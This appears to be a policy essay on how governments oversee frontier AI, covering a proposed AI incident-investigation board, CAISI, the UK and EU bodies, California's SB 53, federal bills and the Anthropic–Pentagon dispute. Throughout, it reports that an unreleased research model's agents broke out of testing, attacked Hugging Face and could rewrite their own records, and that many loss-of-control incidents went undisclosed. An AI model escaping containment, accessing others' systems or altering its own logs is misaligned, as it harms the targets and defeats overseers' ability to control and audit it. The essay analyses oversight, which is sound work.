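Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for an AI equivalent of the NTSB in September 2026. They argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that everyone who had examined OpenAI's records had done so with the company's consent. Under their plan, as summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), a federal body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an inquiry only after a clearly defined trigger and limit it to that incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

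Such a board would have greatly changed the OpenAI inquiry, because investigators could have asked what managers knew in May, searched the training data and run the research model that OpenAI had locked away.

People may speak less freely under legal compulsion. METR's investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but a company that expects a subpoena may send lawyers to every conversation. The NTSB's experience suggests that a board can limit this problem by having no role in punishment. Other agencies could still punish the company, though, as California is now trying to do.

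The evidence is also harder to secure than wreckage. An airliner's recorders survive a crash and the crew cannot rewrite them, but OpenAI's agents could have rewritten their own message board. Investigators who arrived after an attack could find only what the agents had left. Congress would therefore need to require developers, long before any accident, to keep records that their agents cannot access.

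Deciding what to investigate would be difficult too. The NTSB's duties depend mostly on deaths, injuries and damage, which people can count. But the most informative AI incidents may have harmed nobody. Narrow criteria for opening an investigation would miss these incidents, while broader ones could give a small staff more cases than it could handle.

A board also acts only after something has gone wrong, so it would be too late to help if the first failure were a disaster that killed millions. It would be most useful for studying smaller failures that resemble the start of a large one.

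The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 to study major computer break-ins. The board had no power to compel evidence, and several of its members worked for technology companies. Even so, it concluded in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025, after a change of administration, the department dismissed all the board's members in the middle of an inquiry into Chinese break-ins at telephone companies. A new administration could close an AI board inside a department just as easily.

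### What governments can see today

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers take part voluntarily. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence because it concentrates on national security and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

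On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order bars agencies from requiring a licence or approval. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models it covers. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it thought would chill free speech and innovation (Newsday, 2026).

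Three months later the government had still not published the framework for these reviews. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing it only with the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture. The signatories included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which agree on little else about regulation. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a completed review means officials found a model safe, or only that they had 30 days to protect government networks from it.

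The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has tested frontier models since 2024, sometimes before release. It publishes much of its research and some of its results. But no British law requires developers to give it access to their models or to act on its findings.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, so a company with revenue of $30 billion could owe $900 million. A scientific panel advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts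 in June.

| Body | What it can demand | What the public sees | What it can do about a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the June order (US) | Nothing; developers volunteer | Some evaluations, but not the framework for reviews | Advise and warn |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing; developers volunteer | Research and some test results | Advise and warn |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents and access to the model | Limited, because the law protects trade secrets | Fine the developer, or restrict or withdraw the model |
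| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | An anonymised yearly summary | Leave enforcement to the attorney general |

Taxpayers fund all four, and no developer can choose its regulator except by leaving the market, so they do better than any of the audit laws on who selects and pays the checker. They differ mainly in access and consequences, and the European law is much the strongest on both on paper. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This gap is important because an unreleased research model carried out most of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

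### California's bet on disclosure

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't tell them how to manage those risks. It also "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, the government trusts companies to manage the risks but can verify what they say, which is supposed to produce that evidence.

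California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The office also receives incident reports, which are exempt from public-records law, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors to check either kind of document. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

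The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the main kinds are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Deceptive behaviour by a model can also count, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had injured nobody and were being evaluated at the time. On 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026).

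A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That principle is sensible, but hundreds of agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company is close to what the law's supporters feared. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

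Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to ensure that serious incidents are reported to it. The simplest fix would be to require a report whenever a model gains access to someone else's computers without permission, even if no one is hurt or the developer calls it a test.

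### Who could stop a release?

No US law yet lets a federal regulator routinely stop a frontier model from going on sale. Members of Congress began proposing one within days of OpenAI's admission. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators drafted another bill that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

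By December the main proposals included Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer reports that the MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block a dangerous model, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

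The difference matters most when officials are unsure or slow. If a developer needs approval, it has to convince the government before it can release a model. If the government has to block a release, officials have to find the danger and act in time. Drug regulators require approval, and their critics have long complained that officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one. An AI regulator might be just as cautious. But an agency that had to prove danger would lack reliable tests, as auditors do, and the developer could release its model when the evidence was unclear.

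The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could learn about a model months before release, which would make a power to block it more useful. They could also see internal models, which an approval rule triggered by release would miss. But they could grow too close to the staff they work beside. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every US nuclear plant, has limited how long they stay at one site. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

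Anthropic has proposed giving the government a narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the evaluators who look for such risks, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it matched proposals the company had advocated since June.

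A high threshold protects companies from officials who dislike them, and Anthropic has particular reason to want that protection. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a risk that nobody can measure well. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe within a year would arguably not count as imminent, even though the expected harm could be enormous.

### What the authorities learned in 2026

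Hugging Face, rather than a government, discovered the attack on it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). Private researchers found the German wiki. Britain's government testers did a little better, reporting an incident involving Claude that was separate from the four in Anthropic's September assessment.

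Authorities learned more once they used legal powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th, and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

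If the figures are right, a few weeks of official pressure produced a count about three times as high as the public one. They warrant some caution because they come from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI might describe many of the 80 incidents as minor. Still, any estimate of how often a developer gets caught requires the number of undisclosed incidents, which no volunteer or invited auditor had supplied.

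The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as central to the case. A state can go to court to enforce its demands, but that takes time, and the company knows far better than the state which records matter.

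OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had found. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' agents did break into outside systems, which supports part of his answer, but similar failures elsewhere are no defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own.

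Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than frontier AI. He wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. The unfair competition law also allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents, each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit could owe only $200,000. If it counted a million misled customers, each could owe $2.5 billion. The changes Bonta seeks may matter more than either penalty, because a court could impose safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the company.

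The case will take time to decide, and Bonta is an elected official who could gain from suing an unpopular company. The public has some protection against that motive because he has to prove his claims in front of a judge and OpenAI can answer them publicly. The reviews under the June executive order offer no such opportunity.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government was also in a bitter dispute with one of the developers it was testing. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work, usually to guard against sabotage or spying through the supplier's products.

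The government had serious reasons for its position. Armed forces cannot easily plan around a product whose maker may object to a lawful mission. Elected leaders, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for how they use force. A developer can also change a model's behaviour through updates, so the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was a security risk.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, with the majority accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that the company had requested a rehearing on 13 October.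 The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reported that the appeals ruling still stood.

The rulings concern different laws, so both could be right. A supplier could pose a real risk to military planning even if officials were punishing it for what it said. Either way, the government was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a model, but the public needs a regulator that will sometimes want more of them.

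The dispute makes wide government discretion over frontier models look more dangerous. In June Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the voluntary executive order a step in the right direction, but told the Associated Press that leaving so much to the NSA's director could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then fighting Anthropic in court. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the reviews, but because the framework is secret, there would be little chance of finding any.

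Pressure of this kind can also affect what companies agree to. Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House accord on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against the company. He may have thought the accord worthwhile, but a company in that position also has reasons to sign that are unrelated to safety.

Congress has separated promoting an industry from regulating it before. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power. In 1996, after the ValuJet crash, it ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation. All three main AI bills that Transformer compared would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. CAISI's testers already work there, which is a practical advantage. But the department's main job is to help American companies grow and export, so the bills would create the same conflict that Congress removed from nuclear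 power and aviation.
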